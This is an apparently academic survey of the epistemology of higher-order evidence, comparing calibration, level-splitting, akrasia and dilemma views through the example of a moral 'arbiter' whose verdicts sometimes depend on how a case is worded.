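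A related proposal is that some moral convictions are hinges. The image comes from Wittgenstein, who thought that we can question some things only if we hold others fixed, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Ranalli (2021), in *Moral hinges and steadfastness*, uses the idea to explain why it seems rational to stand firmer on fundamental convictions than on ordinary beliefs when other people disagree. He argues that hinges explain this difference better than two alternatives do. One appeals to the way a conviction supports a person's other beliefs, and the other to how morally bad it would be to give the conviction up or get it wrong.

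If there are moral hinges, they should be as secure against evidence of framing effects as against disagreement, because moral inquiry depends on them whatever the source of doubt. That would protect the belief that it is wrong to torture a child for pleasure, but not verdict 17, which the arbiter can question without giving up moral inquiry. The arbiter's conviction that wording is morally irrelevant might also be a hinge, but holding it fixed only strengthens the case for doubting verdict 17.

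Cullity, in *Moral Disagreement, Self-Trust, and Complacency*, asks when knowing that others disagree should lead someone to suspend a moral belief. He defends three principles that together permit a provisional form of moral self-trust. He also argues that these principles reveal a distinctive kind of pragmatic encroachment in ethics, where practical considerations affect how much support a moral belief needs.

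In a disagreement with someone else, self-trust can give a person reason to favor their own opinion. But the arbiter would have reached both verdicts itself, one from the description it happened to read and the other from a different wording, so trust in its own judgment gives it no reason to prefer the first. And if that trust is only provisional, evidence that a fifth of its verdicts depend on wording seems like the sort of thing that should limit that trust.

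In *Moral Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Higher-Order Evidence*, Tiozzo responds to Sarah McGrath's 2008 argument that a belief isn't knowledge if we have reason to think that someone who rejects it is as good a judge as we are. McGrath argued that many of our moral beliefs, such as those about abortion or the death penalty, are like this. Tiozzo replies that merely having higher-order evidence doesn't defeat a belief. He distinguishes having good reasons for a belief from holding it rationally. Evidence of our own unreliability doesn't remove our reasons, and he denies that it prevents us from reasoning well from them. A belief becomes irrational when we come to think that it is irrational and keep it anyway.

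People rarely think this about their moral convictions, even when they know that capable people disagree. Tiozzo concludes that disagreement seldom threatens moral knowledge. He says only empirical research could settle how people respond to such disagreement, but he cites findings that people tend to keep their moral judgments when they can't give reasons for them.

Tiozzo's account covers higher-order evidence in general, so it applies to the arbiter too. If four-fifths of the arbiter's verdicts are stable, it has no reason to believe that verdict 17 is irrational. The same is true of the other 99, so none of the 100 would lose its standing. This is hard to accept, because the arbiter could then remain 0.99 sure of every verdict while expecting about 14 to be wrong. The account concerns whether a belief survives, whereas the news about framing mainly affects how strong the belief should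 be.

This view also seems to reward agents for ignoring evidence that they are unreliable. If two arbiters receive the same evidence of unreliability, the one that refuses to draw any conclusion from it may keep its rational belief, while the one that accepts it may not. Tiozzo agrees that ignoring such evidence is a fault, but says the fault may lie in what the agent believes about its belief, or in its competence as a reasoner, rather than in the original belief. An arbiter deciding how far to trust verdict 17 can't set that fault aside so easily.

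### The charge of dogmatism

Skipper's example of Miss Modest shows what critics find objectionable about standing firm, even when nobody disagrees with the believer. Miss Modest believes she is more intelligent than the average person, and she reached this belief by judging a large body of evidence impeccably. Then she reads that most people overrate their own intelligence. If she stays just as confident, she is in effect treating herself as an exception without any independent reason to think she is one. An arbiter that remains 0.99 sure about the nurse does the same. It accepts that one in five verdicts like this depends on the wording, but treats verdict 17 as if it couldn't be one of them.

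The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be shockingly irresponsible for Aisha to set off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers, relying on her calculation. It also reports that Kelly later argued, in a 2013 paper, that dogmatism in such cases isn't inherently irrational.

In *Higher-Order Evidence in Science*, Justin (2024) argues that the steadfast view would also make common scientific practices irrational, such as evaluating evidence in systematic reviews. In his main example, Max tests a new antibiotic at the end of a ten-hour shift and finds it no better than an existing one. She then reads that researchers working in such conditions botch half of their experiments. A defender of the steadfast view can agree that she would be foolish to ignore this, because a botched experiment changes what the bacteria in the dishes show about the drug, much as the red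 light did in Coco's case. The example would be harder to answer if Max had done the experiment properly and doubted only her reasoning about the results.

A better reply to the charge of dogmatism is that people need not always be able to tell whether they are meeting a standard of rationality. Titelbaum compares his view to the rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to take the steps necessary for doing it. People can't learn from that rule what they ought to do, and those who are wrong about this will take steps they shouldn't. Neither fact is an objection to the rule. Likewise, the steadfast rule applies only to someone who judged the evidence correctly. If Ben wrongly thinks that he did and keeps his answer, his mistake began with his sum.

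Titelbaum is right that this doesn't refute the rule. Someone can break any plausible standard while believing they are keeping it, and an arbiter could also miscalculate its own reliability. But the arbiter is much worse placed to follow the steadfast rule than to calibrate. Suppose that in all 100 cases the moral reasons justify a credence of 0.99 in the right answer. If the arbiter followed the rule perfectly, its total score would be 0.01 on the squared-distance measure, where lower is better. In practice, all its verdicts seem well founded to it, so if it tries to follow the rule, it will stay at 0.99 on all 100, including the 14 that are wrong, and score 13.73. If it calibrated at 0.86, it would score 12.04.

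An arbiter that condemned the nurse because of the word "lied" would feel just as entitled to stand firm as one that weighed the reasons correctly. Kelly's later view would require both to become less confident, but it doesn't remove this difficulty, because how far each should move still depends on which answer the reasons really support.

Titelbaum says that he is evaluating people's beliefs and intentions, not telling anyone what to do. On this reading, the steadfast view can explain what is better about the careful arbiter's verdict, even if neither arbiter can use the view to decide how confident to be. He also suggests that standing firm seems so unreasonable because we usually do well to trust testimony and wrongly extend that trust to testimony about what rationality requires. This explanation fits the case of the thousand mathematicians better than it fits framing, because nobody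 has told the arbiter what the moral reasons in the nurse's case support.

Titelbaum offers a last option to readers who accept his premise about akrasia but still can't believe that Greg should hold out against the mathematicians. They can treat the case as a rational dilemma, in which Greg makes a mistake whether or not he concedes anything. If the same is true of framing, an arbiter that judged the nurse correctly is at fault whether it keeps its confidence or lowers it.

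## Level-splitting: keep the verdict and doubt its support

A level-splitting arbiter accepts, given the news about framing, that it may have misjudged the moral reasons, but denies that the news bears on whether the nurse acted wrongly. If those reasons justify a credence of 0.99 that the nurse did, the arbiter stays at 0.99.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Allen Coates, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Timothy Williamson, Brian Weatherson and Ralph Wedgwood as defenders of this view. Its attraction is that every piece of evidence counts towards the question it is about. Its drawback is that epistemic akrasia can be rational. Coates accepts this in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia*, arguing that someone can have sufficient evidence both for a belief and for the judgment that the belief is irrational.

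The arbiter's own akrasia would be mild. Suppose that in each case the moral reasons justify a credence of 0.99 in one answer or the other. If the arbiter's verdicts are right 86% of the time, they match the answer that the reasons favor about 87% of the time. So the arbiter should still think that the reasons probably support verdict 17. But its estimate of the credence they warrant, averaged over the possibilities that they favor the verdict or the opposite answer, is 0.86 (0.87 × 0.99 + 0.13 × 0.01), while its actual credence is 0.99.

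### The argument from rules

Why would anyone accept such a mismatch? Lasonen-Aarnio's answer is that the alternatives are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simple version of the problem she starts from, in which Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel:

1. Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel.
2. She still has those readings after the warning about oxygen, so her total evidence still entails it.
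3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So rationality still requires her to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. According to believers in higher-order defeat, rationality now requires her to suspend judgment.
6. If they are right, rationality requires her to violate a requirement of rationality.

Calibrationists can reject the third step. Christensen in effect does so when he says that Alicia's credence in a conclusion that her premises entail should fall to 0.7. But calibrationists who reject this step need to say which rules people should follow instead, and the problem extends beyond entailment.

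Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, considers a rule on which you should believe what you seem to see, unless you have reason to think that appearances are a bad guide in your situation. Suppose it looks to you as if it is snowing, and then you get strong but misleading evidence that a drug makes you misjudge how things look to you. This isn't evidence that appearances are a bad guide to the weather, and it really does look to you as if it is snowing, so under the rule you should still believe that it is.

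Anyone who thinks you should give up the belief therefore needs a theory on which a belief is rational only if it comes from following correct rules (or at least doesn't break them) and you lack strong evidence that it is flawed. But they usually add that you ought to suspend judgment. There must then be a correct rule requiring that, so two correct rules give opposite instructions.

One remedy is to add an exception to the first rule so that it doesn't apply when you have evidence that you are misapplying it. But you could also get evidence that you have misapplied the amended rule or that it is wrong. A second exception would have the same weakness.

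Another remedy is to let the rule about defeat outrank the rule about perception. A meta-rule must then settle the ranking, and you could get evidence that you have applied it badly too. Either the meta-rules go on without end, or some rule can't be defeated by any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks why, if one rule can be immune to defeat, the ordinary rules about Aisha's fuel shouldn't be immune too. Saying that you are at fault whatever you do doesn't help, because most believers in defeat want to add that suspending judgment is the lesser fault, which again requires a ranking.

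The last remedy is a single master rule, or "Über-rule", that assigns the right response to every possible situation, including those in which people have reason to doubt themselves. Since there is only one rule, no rules can conflict. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines someone who has a chart of the whole rule and hears from a trustworthy oracle that its recommendation for their present situation is wrong. The oracle's word seems to defeat whatever the chart recommends. She grants that leaving the rule undefined for such situations may work, but doubts that anyone could state the resulting rule in a finite, informative way or use it for guidance. An Über-rule would also mean that the rules people ordinarily reason by were never correct.

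Darren Bradley defended the Über-rule against Lasonen-Aarnio in 2019. He accepts that the rule would be unwieldy and perhaps infinitely long, and that no simple principles connect people's circumstances with what they ought to believe. But he thinks it still applies to everyone, even someone who gets misleading evidence against it and rationally becomes less sure of it. This answers the oracle objection, because a rule can be correct for people who have reason to doubt it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about guidance. The arbiter could use calibration as a rough approximation to the rule, but Lasonen-Aarnio would ask how it knows the approximation is good.

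Others resist the argument at different points. Justin notes that Klemens Kappel thinks a version of evidentialism, the view that people should believe what their evidence supports, could serve as a workable master rule. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee argues that some theories of defeat escape her main argument, though two further problems she raises threaten them too.

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when there is strong evidence that it isn't. If you get evidence that a rule is flawed, perhaps you should believe that it is flawed, but it doesn't follow that you should stop following it. (She agrees that people who ignore such evidence are open to criticism, because they show bad habits of thought, but denies that this makes the belief irrational.)

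Her argument works best against the claim that every rule can be defeated. It gives good reason to think doubt has to stop somewhere, but not that it should stop at the arbiter's way of weighing honesty against a patient's distress. The arbiter has evidence that this weighing often goes wrong, but none that it is bad at turning a flip rate into a credence. Such evidence would raise a new problem, but the mere possibility of finding it seems a poor reason for the arbiter to ignore the evidence it already has.

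### Luck, better beliefs and a perfect record

Horowitz (2014), in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, argues that akrasia licenses bad reasoning and irrational action. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio 2021), a reply to her and others, includes her main example. Sam, a detective, works through the night and correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy is a jewel thief. His partner then tells him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine of the last ten times, and that he is almost always wrong about what the evidence supports. If level-splitting is right, Sam can stay confident that Lucy is a thief while believing that his evidence probably doesn't support that conclusion.

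Sam can't credit his evidence for being right about Lucy, so it seems he has to think he got lucky. The arbiter has to think the same about some of its verdicts. It expects about 99 of the 100 to be right, but it expects the reasons to favor only about 87 of them. So it must expect at least 12 verdicts to be right even though the reasons favor the opposite answer. Yet reasons that justify a credence of 0.99 should favor the wrong answer only about once in 100 cases.

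Sam might instead conclude that his evidence is misleading, since he thinks it points away from the real thief. Horowitz allows that people can sometimes reasonably conclude this about their total evidence. But Sam can identify the belief that he thinks his evidence fails to support, and he can change it to avoid being misled. The arbiter could just as easily lower its credence from 0.99 to 0.86, to match its own estimate of what the reasons warrant.

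Horowitz's most damaging objection is that akrasia permits bootstrapping, in which someone uses a suspect method to certify its own reliability. The arbiter could use its confidence about the nurse to count verdict 17 as correct, do the same with the other 99 verdicts, and give itself a perfect score.

Suppose that errors are independent and that an agent immune to framing is right 95% of the time. It would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 verdicts right, while an agent that is right 86% of the time would have a chance of about 3 in 10 million. A perfect score is therefore about 21,000 times as likely if the arbiter is immune. If the arbiter began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against being immune, it would end with odds of 21 to 1 in favor, even without rereading any of the cases in different words. Because it is only 0.99 sure of each verdict, it might allow for one mistake, but a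 score of 99 would still be almost 7,000 times as likely from an immune agent.

A level-splitter could forbid this by saying that the arbiter should judge its reliability only by evidence such as the framing experiments. But the level-splitter would then have to explain why the arbiter, if it may be 0.99 sure that the nurse acted wrongly, can't use that as a premise when it works out how often it is right. Calibrationists can answer that the verdict came from the reasoning under suspicion, which they think is also why the arbiter shouldn't be 0.99 sure.

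Justin extends his complaint about routine science to level-splitting. In another of his examples, a compound appears to cut bacterial growth by 20%, but the researcher's significance test gives a p-value of 0.2, well above the usual limit of 0.05. If the compound really works, a level-splitter would supposedly let her keep believing that it does while doubting that her belief is rational. But a p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Like news of a botched experiment, it bears on what her data show, so a level-splitter can agree that she should become less confident.

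### When akrasia seems rational

Hawthorne and colleagues think that Horowitz's arguments from luck and misleading evidence assume too much. People can't think they were lucky to form a true belief if they don't know that they have the belief. In one of their examples, ancient texts persuade you that knowledge excludes belief. You know that your spouse is a good person and want to keep knowing it, so you conclude that you shouldn't believe it. But knowing something does involve believing it, so you still believe it and are akratic, and your only mistake is an innocent one about what belief is. Someone with a mistaken theory of evidence can also be akratic without seeming unreasonable. The arbiter has neither excuse, because it has a list of its verdicts and no unusual theory of belief or evidence.

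They also point out that two claims can each be probable without being probable together. So it might be rational for Sam to hold both beliefs without combining them, which Horowitz's reasoning requires him to do. This reply helps only if his confidence is modest. If he is 0.99 sure that Lucy did it and 0.9 sure that his evidence doesn't support this, he must be at least 0.89 sure that both are true.

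They say that whether Sam is irrational depends on the details. In their variant there are ten suspects, and Sam remembers that everyone except Lucy has an alibi. His partner tells him that in about half of such cases he has mixed up who had an alibi. They argue that this casts no doubt on any particular memory, just as an author's admission that her book contains errors casts no doubt on any particular sentence. But Sam's conclusion that Lucy is guilty depends on all ten memories being right, and his record suggests an even chance that at least one is wrong. That conclusion can therefore become doubtful even though each memory remains probable.

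The case for level-splitting is stronger when it relies on perception. Chloe looks at an unmarked clock and is rightly 0.6 confident that its hand is at 20. If the hand were at 19 or 21, the rational credence that it is at 20 would be 0.2, so she should expect the rational credence to average only 0.44. She should therefore think that her own credence can't be too low and may well be too high.

Horowitz accepts that akrasia can be rational in cases like this. Suppose Chloe gives each of the three positions a credence of one third. Her credence that the hand is at 19 or 21 should then be two thirds. But if the hand is at one of those positions, the rational credence in that claim is only one third, because if it is at 19, for example, she can rule out 21 but not 18 or 20. So she should also be two-thirds sure that her credence in the claim ought to be only one third.

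Horowitz, whose own version uses a dartboard, calls this kind of evidence "falsity-guiding". Among the positions Chloe can't rule out, her evidence supports the claim only where the claim is false. She can work this out in advance, so she should expect her evidence to be misleading. Sam has no reason to expect this, because a detective's evidence usually points to the guilty person.

Hawthorne and colleagues reply with cases that lack this feature. In one, a pointer is at position 10 on a circle of 100 positions, and an observer can locate it only to within two positions on either side. The claim she is assessing is that the pointer is at 8, 10, 12 or 14. The table shows the credence in this claim that would be rational at each position she can't rule out, if she treats the possible positions as equally likely.

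| Actual position | Positions she couldn't rule out | Is the claim true? | Rational credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 to 10 | Yes | 2/5 |
| 9 | 7 to 11 | No | 2/5 |
| 10 | 8 to 12 | Yes | 3/5 |
| 11 | 9 to 13 | No | 2/5 |
| 12 | 10 to 14 | Yes | 3/5 |

With the pointer at 10, her credence in the claim should be 3/5. Her credence that the rational figure is only 2/5 should also be 3/5, since the rational figure is 2/5 at 8, 9 and 11. Yet her evidence is a fairly good guide to whether the claim is true, because it favors the claim at two of the three positions where the claim is true and at neither of the positions where it is false.

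These examples make it hard to claim that akrasia is always irrational, or that the exceptions all involve falsity-guiding evidence. Calibrationists may need to allow exceptions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a puzzle about someone who gets good evidence against the principle that higher-order evidence should change their beliefs. If they abandon the principle in response, they lose their reason for abandoning it. Christensen's solution is for them to keep following the principle while doubting that it is correct, which is a kind of akrasia.

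But the observer's credence of 3/5 already takes into account everything she knows about where the pointer might be, including the limits of her eyesight, whereas the arbiter's credence of 0.99 leaves out the fact that about 14 in 100 of its verdicts are wrong. *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that some akratic beliefs are rational, and that typical ones are irrational for reasons that don't come from akrasia as such. If that is right, the arbiter's fault is that it ignores evidence about how likely its verdict is to be true, not that its two levels fail to match.

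### Doubting a peer's grounds instead of one's own

Moral disagreement might seem to offer a more defensible form of level-splitting. Turnbull and Sampson's *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* describes two friends who regard each other as equally good moral reasoners. Brenna thinks eating animals is permissible, partly because their shared culture accepts it. Peyton thinks it is wrong and that cultural acceptance is irrelevant. Turnbull and Sampson assume that people can sometimes rationally keep a belief when a peer disagrees. They argue that Peyton may then believe both that eating animals is wrong and that the relevant considerations, as Brenna understands them, do not support this. They call this a moral divergence belief, and they think it shows humility because Peyton acknowledges that she might think differently if she came to see the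 considerations as Brenna does.

This belief easily survives Horowitz's objections. Peyton doesn't have to think she was lucky, because she thinks the considerations she accepts support her view, and she has no better supported belief to move to. But the belief survives because it isn't akratic. Peyton doubts that her view follows from Brenna's grounds, and anyone who disagrees with someone else about what matters can doubt that their view follows from the other person's grounds without doubting their own grounds.

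The arbiter could similarly believe that the nurse acted wrongly but that the reasons, as it might have weighed them under another wording, do not support that verdict. There is a one-in-five chance that this is true of verdict 17. The arbiter needs to know why it should trust the weighing it did over the one it might have done. Turnbull and Sampson say that Peyton may hold her belief only if she has a high degree of justified confidence both that eating animals is wrong and that cultural acceptance is irrelevant. On Jennifer Lackey's view, which they use to spell this out, she also needs something that breaks the symmetry between her and Brenna. For example, she might know that she isn't depressed or suffering side effects from medication, without knowing the same about Brenna. Nothing like this favors one of the arbiter's weighings over the other, because the same agent would have done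 both in the same condition.

They also suggest, more helpfully, that Peyton can lower her credence a little out of respect for Brenna's judgment and still believe that eating animals is wrong. The arbiter, with a credence of 0.86, could likewise go on believing that the nurse acted wrongly. But calibrationists also recommend lowering one's credence in this way.

### Knowing about a bias and not correcting for it

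People often end up in something like the level-splitter's position without a theory to defend it. In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, Elga (2003) describes reading psychological studies which found that most people overrate their own abilities and prospects. He was convinced, and had no reason to think he was an exception. But the studies had no effect on his opinion of himself whenever he made dinner, wrote a paper or saw a friend. He says that if he had learned that people overestimate how long they spend in elevators, he would easily have lowered his own estimate.

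This bothered him because he accepts that people should not hold beliefs that go against what they reasonably think their evidence supports. He had criticised a friend, Daria, for breaking this norm. She agreed that he had shown her strong evidence against astrology and that she had no comparable evidence for it, but she went on believing in it just as firmly because it made her happy.

Elga considers the excuse that the studies are merely statistical, and so give nobody a reason to think less of themselves in a particular respect on a particular occasion. He replies that a pilot who learns mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high should lower her estimate of her own altitude. The reply applies to the arbiter, whose evidence is also statistical. Unlike the pilot, though, the arbiter knows only how often it goes wrong and not which way to correct, so it can only become less sure.

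Telling people about the tendency to overrate oneself doesn't seem to cure it. Elga cites experiments by Emily Pronin and colleagues in which participants who had been told about it accepted that other people had inflated opinions of themselves, but insisted that their own self-assessments were accurate or too modest, much as Miss Modest made an exception of herself.

In partial defence of himself, Elga says that he lowers his opinion of himself when he thinks about the studies but forgets to when he is busy. He breaks the norm only while he isn't attending to it, and he would correct himself if someone made him stop and think. Daria breaks it even when she sees the conflict. A level-splitting arbiter is like her, although it appeals to moral reasons rather than its own happiness. It can consider the flip rate and its credence of 0.99 together and still find nothing to correct.

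An arbiter that wavered as Elga does would be 0.86 sure of verdict 17 when reviewing its record and 0.99 sure when absorbed in the nurse's case. This wavering is easier to excuse than Daria's stubbornness, but the correction would disappear whenever the arbiter went back to judging cases.

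## Views that judge the agent by two standards

If the arbiter stays 0.99 sure of every verdict, it disregards evidence that about 14 of them are wrong. If it drops to 0.86, it may be less sure that the nurse acted wrongly than the moral reasons justify. Several philosophers think both complaints are fair, because the arbiter is subject to two genuine standards and can't fully meet both. They disagree about what the standards are, and about whether one of them should determine the arbiter's final confidence.

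### Dilemmas that have a best answer

Christensen thinks that drugged Alicia should lower her confidence to about 0.7 in a conclusion that her two premises entail. But the drug gives her no reason to doubt the premises, and if she is still 0.99 sure of each, the laws of probability require her to be at least 0.98 sure of the conclusion. In *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, Christensen (2021) argues that someone in this position violates a requirement of rationality whatever she believes.

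He calls this an epistemic dilemma. Some philosophers use the term only where no option is best, but Christensen thinks that lowering one's confidence is clearly the most rational response, though an imperfect one. He says it leaves a "residue", a term he borrows from Rosalind Hursthouse's work on moral dilemmas. Horowitz has suggested that losing confidence might be fully rational, because rational belief depends on a perspective that leaves out some of one's evidence. Christensen replies that being surer of some premises than of what follows from them is a fault in anyone's beliefs.

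The conflict also arises outside logic. Bao, a detective, correctly infers from the forensic evidence that Jocko is guilty, then hears that someone has slipped Bao a drug that badly distorts such reasoning 99% of the time. As with Ye's detective, the drug doesn't make guilt a worse explanation of the evidence, so Bao must either reject the best explanation or ignore the drug.

The idea of a residue helps with Kelly's complaint that calibration treats careful and careless reasoners alike. Suppose the moral reasons justify a credence of 0.99 that the nurse acted wrongly. An arbiter that recognised this and then dropped to 0.86 is 0.13 too low. An arbiter that misjudged the reasons, excused the nurse and then calibrated has a credence of only 0.14 that the nurse acted wrongly. This is 0.85 too low, so its response leaves a much larger residue.

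In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen argues that we should expect rationality to make impossible demands once agents can think about their own thinking. They then have to reason well and also respect evidence about how well they reason, and that evidence is sometimes misleading. He adds that calling a belief irrational need not mean blaming anyone for it, since nobody blames a person with schizophrenia for having delusions. Smithies objects that there can be no value in meeting all the requirements of rationality if doing so is impossible. Christensen replies that a more efficient car is better than a less efficient one, even though no car could be perfectly efficient.

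### Rules for fallible agents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, DiPaolo distinguishes ideal norms, which define perfection for everyone, from non-ideal norms, which tell imperfect agents how to approach it, given their flaws. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, illustrates this with a restaurant bill. An agent that never made mistakes in division would waste time checking the answer, but people sometimes ought to check. Non-ideal norms are therefore not just more lenient versions of ideal ones. A perfect arbiter would stay 0.99 confident after hearing about framing, but the actual arbiter should become less sure.

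Schwarz is inclined to agree, but he doubts that DiPaolo has explained when the second-best rules apply. DiPaolo thinks that a disposition to make mistakes is enough. But if an agent makes mistakes only because it doesn't try, arguably it should try. It is also unclear whether the rules apply because of the disposition itself or because of the agent's evidence about it. Before the arbiter heard about the experiments, its verdicts already depended on wording, but it had no reason to suspect this. If the disposition itself matters, its credence of 0.99 was too high even then.

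Joshua Schechter suggests that an agent's limits may also reduce what it has to do. Imperfect agents are bad at checking themselves as well as at reasoning, so perhaps they may stop once they have done what they can, even if a more ideal agent would keep revising. This wouldn't excuse an arbiter that stayed at 0.99 on verdict 17, because moving to 0.86 takes almost no effort. The suggestion matters more for larger tasks, such as testing all 100 verdicts under ten new wordings each. That would take 1,000 new judgments, and the arbiter might then find evidence that it compares the results badly. Schechter's suggestion would allow it to stop at some point without being at fault, although doubts would remain.

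### Plans to make and plans to follow

Schoenfield thinks that the distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make explains why evidence of unreliability matters. Suppose you need to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late. "Leave at 10:30" is the best plan to follow, because you would leave on time if you kept to it, but "Leave at 10" may be the best plan to make, because you won't keep to it.

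Schoenfield's *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015) describes a perfectly rational agent who programs a robot, before it has any evidence, with the credences it will have given each body of evidence. If certain weather data make rain likely, she will want the robot to expect rain on those data even if it also gets evidence that its reasoning is faulty, because faulty reasoning wouldn't make rain less likely. The best plan to follow therefore ignores evidence of unreliability, but an agent that might fail to follow its plan also has to consider what will happen when it tries.

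The table compares two plans for the arbiter. As before, the moral reasons always justify a credence of 0.99 in the right answer, the arbiter gets 86 verdicts right, and a lower total squared distance is better.

| Plan | Total if followed perfectly | Total if the arbiter tries to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Be 0.99 sure of the answer the reasons favor | 0.01 | 13.73 |
| Be 0.86 sure of the answer the reasons favor | 1.96 | 12.04 |

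On Schoenfield's account, dropping to 0.86 is the better plan to make even though staying at 0.99 is the better plan to follow, so calibrationists are right about verdict 17 if "rational" refers to plans to make.

Schoenfield applies this to anyone who rationally believes that they are fallible, whether or not they are, so her advice can differ from DiPaolo's. An arbiter might be immune to framing but have the same evidence about agents of its kind. If the second-best rules apply only to agents who are actually disposed to make mistakes, this arbiter should keep its confidence at 0.99. On Schoenfield's view, it should drop to 0.86, because it has no way of knowing that it is immune.

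Schoenfield also points out that a calibrating agent should still want the credences its original evidence supports. If the arbiter could take a pill that gave it whatever credence the moral reasons alone justify, it should do so rather than settle for 0.86. A pilot who took such a pill would fly on to Hawaii if she had enough fuel and turn back if she didn't, whereas a pilot with a credence of 0.5 would turn back either way. So the standard set by the moral reasons still matters to a calibrating arbiter, which aims at 0.86 only because it can't tell when it has met that standard.

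Horowitz has two objections. If we judge plans by their results, some of the best may have nothing to do with evidence, such as having a sandwich before difficult reasoning or never believing that there is a spider nearby. Schoenfield defines a plan as an assignment of credences to bodies of evidence, which seems to exclude the sandwich but does not exclude the rule about spiders. That rule might well improve the reasoning of someone who panics at the thought of a spider.

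Horowitz also points out that the best plan to make may differ from one believer to another. Suppose a nervous arbiter drops to 0.5 on everything whenever it tries to calibrate. Its total would be 25, so it would do better to plan on standing firm, which would give a total of 13.73. But its nervousness is surely no reason to be 0.99 sure that the nurse acted wrongly. This objection seems right, because the arbiter's temperament, unlike the flip rate, has no bearing on whether verdict 17 is true. So the best plan to make can't be the whole explanation of why the arbiter should be less confident.

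### Coherence, evidence and good habits

Alex Worsnip distinguishes responding to one's evidence from being coherent, and he thinks that rationality requires only coherence. In an example of his that Christensen discusses, a detective correctly concludes that her evidence doesn't point to anyone. A much better detective then tells her, wrongly, that it shows the vicar did it. Worsnip thinks that she now has good evidence that her evidence points to the vicar, but still not enough evidence that the vicar is guilty. If she follows her evidence, she will believe that it points to the vicar without believing that he is guilty, which is incoherent. She could resolve the conflict by concluding that he is guilty, but she would then be going beyond her evidence.

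If we extend this to credences, the arbiter's evidence supports a credence of 0.99 about the nurse and an estimate of 0.86 for the credence the reasons warrant. Coherence requires the two figures to match. The arbiter can lower its credence to 0.86, or dismiss the news about framing and insist that the reasons warrant 0.99. Worsnip would count the arbiter as rational either way, though each response disregards some of its evidence. Christensen thinks dismissing the news is clearly worse.

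He also objects that, on Worsnip's view, someone who believes that giant lizards run the world could be perfectly rational as long as they also believe their evidence supports this. The example is a good reason not to let coherence determine how confident the arbiter should be, though coherence may still be worth having.

The arbiter doesn't face the detective's conflict about what to believe outright, because it should still think the reasons probably support verdict 17. Jackson (2021), in *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*, proposes a similar division for disagreements between equally good judges. She holds that beliefs and credences are separate states, and that people in such disagreements should lower their credences but keep their beliefs. The arbiter could do the same at a credence of 0.86. Aisha's credence falls to 0.5, so keeping her belief would be much harder to defend.

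Lasonen-Aarnio, who defends level-splitting, uses two standards to explain why standing firm looks bad. An arbiter that stays at 0.99 may be responding correctly to the moral reasons, but it also shows a disposition to ignore what look like conclusive reasons for doubt, which will often lead it into error. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a good rule that occasionally has a bad outcome. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help the arbiter much, because the arbiter still has to choose between a response that may be correct and a habit that is usually better, without knowing whether verdict 17 is an exception.

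### Having justification and believing on its basis

A juror might have seen conclusive evidence of a defendant's guilt but believe the man is guilty only because he dislikes his face. The juror has propositional justification, because his evidence supports the belief, but he lacks doxastic justification, because he hasn't based the belief on that evidence. Paul Silva thinks Aisha is in a similar position. Her readings still justify the belief that she has enough fuel, but the warning prevents her from holding it justifiably. His main argument is that it would be irrational for her to act on the belief. This suggests she doesn't know she has enough fuel, and since her readings support the belief, the problem must be how she holds it.

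Likewise, the moral reasons could justify a credence of 0.99 in verdict 17 although the arbiter can't justifiably have that credence. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel explains why it is hard to say what credence the arbiter should have instead. Nobody can justifiably hold an attitude that they have no justification for. If the original evidence determines what is justified, then 0.86 has no justification, so the arbiter can't justifiably have that credence either. Silva accepts that this leaves the agent with no attitude it can justifiably hold.

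Smithies uses the same distinction but gives different advice. In his 2019 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that Aisha has justification both for her conclusion and for thinking that her readings support it. But she isn't sensitive enough to evidence to hold the belief about support justifiably, so the best she can do is to keep her conclusion and doubt that her readings support it. An arbiter that followed this advice would stay at 0.99 in an akratic state, whereas on DiPaolo's account a fallible arbiter should become less sure. (Christensen describes a later paper in which Smithies's standard for non-ideal agents does require the pilot to lose confidence.)

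Staffel's solution is to distinguish the conclusions people reach from the provisional attitudes they have while still thinking. When Detective Fletcher first looks at the evidence in a murder case, she is 90% confident that Fred did it. She then notices inconsistencies, realises that someone has framed him, and ends up at 2%. Her evidence never supported 90%, but that was a reasonable provisional credence given how far she had got. It would have been unreasonable to start at 2% by assuming the opposite of whatever the evidence seemed to show, even though careful thought would lead her to 2%.

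On Staffel's view, evidence of unreliability turns a conclusion back into a provisional attitude. Claire works out correctly that she and Mallory each owe $25 for lunch, but Mallory gets $27. Claire can reasonably divide her confidence equally between the two answers for now. She can't make that her conclusion, because she knows that the bill has a definite answer and that she can work it out again. For the arbiter, 0.86 would likewise be a placeholder rather than its new opinion about the nurse. This makes good sense if the arbiter knows that the moral reasons justify either 0.99 or 0.01, since 0.86 would then be unjustified as a final opinion.

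But Claire can redo her sum, and a tired detective can sleep on the case. Staffel says that rethinking is pointless unless one can improve on one's earlier reasoning. The arbiter has no clearer state of mind to wait for. If it can get the nurse's case in several new wordings, it has a way to make progress, and a verdict that stayed the same across all of them might count as settled. Otherwise, its placeholder could last indefinitely and would be hard to distinguish from the credence that calibrationists recommend.

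### Which standard decides

Schwarz thinks DiPaolo offers a way to reconcile the two demands but no argument to convince people who don't want to reconcile them. Christensen objects more broadly to assigning the demands to separate kinds of norm. The agent still violates something that is generally part of thinking well, so the conflict remains. These views also imply that, in one sense, Aisha could be perfectly rational to remain certain despite overwhelming evidence that she can't think straight.

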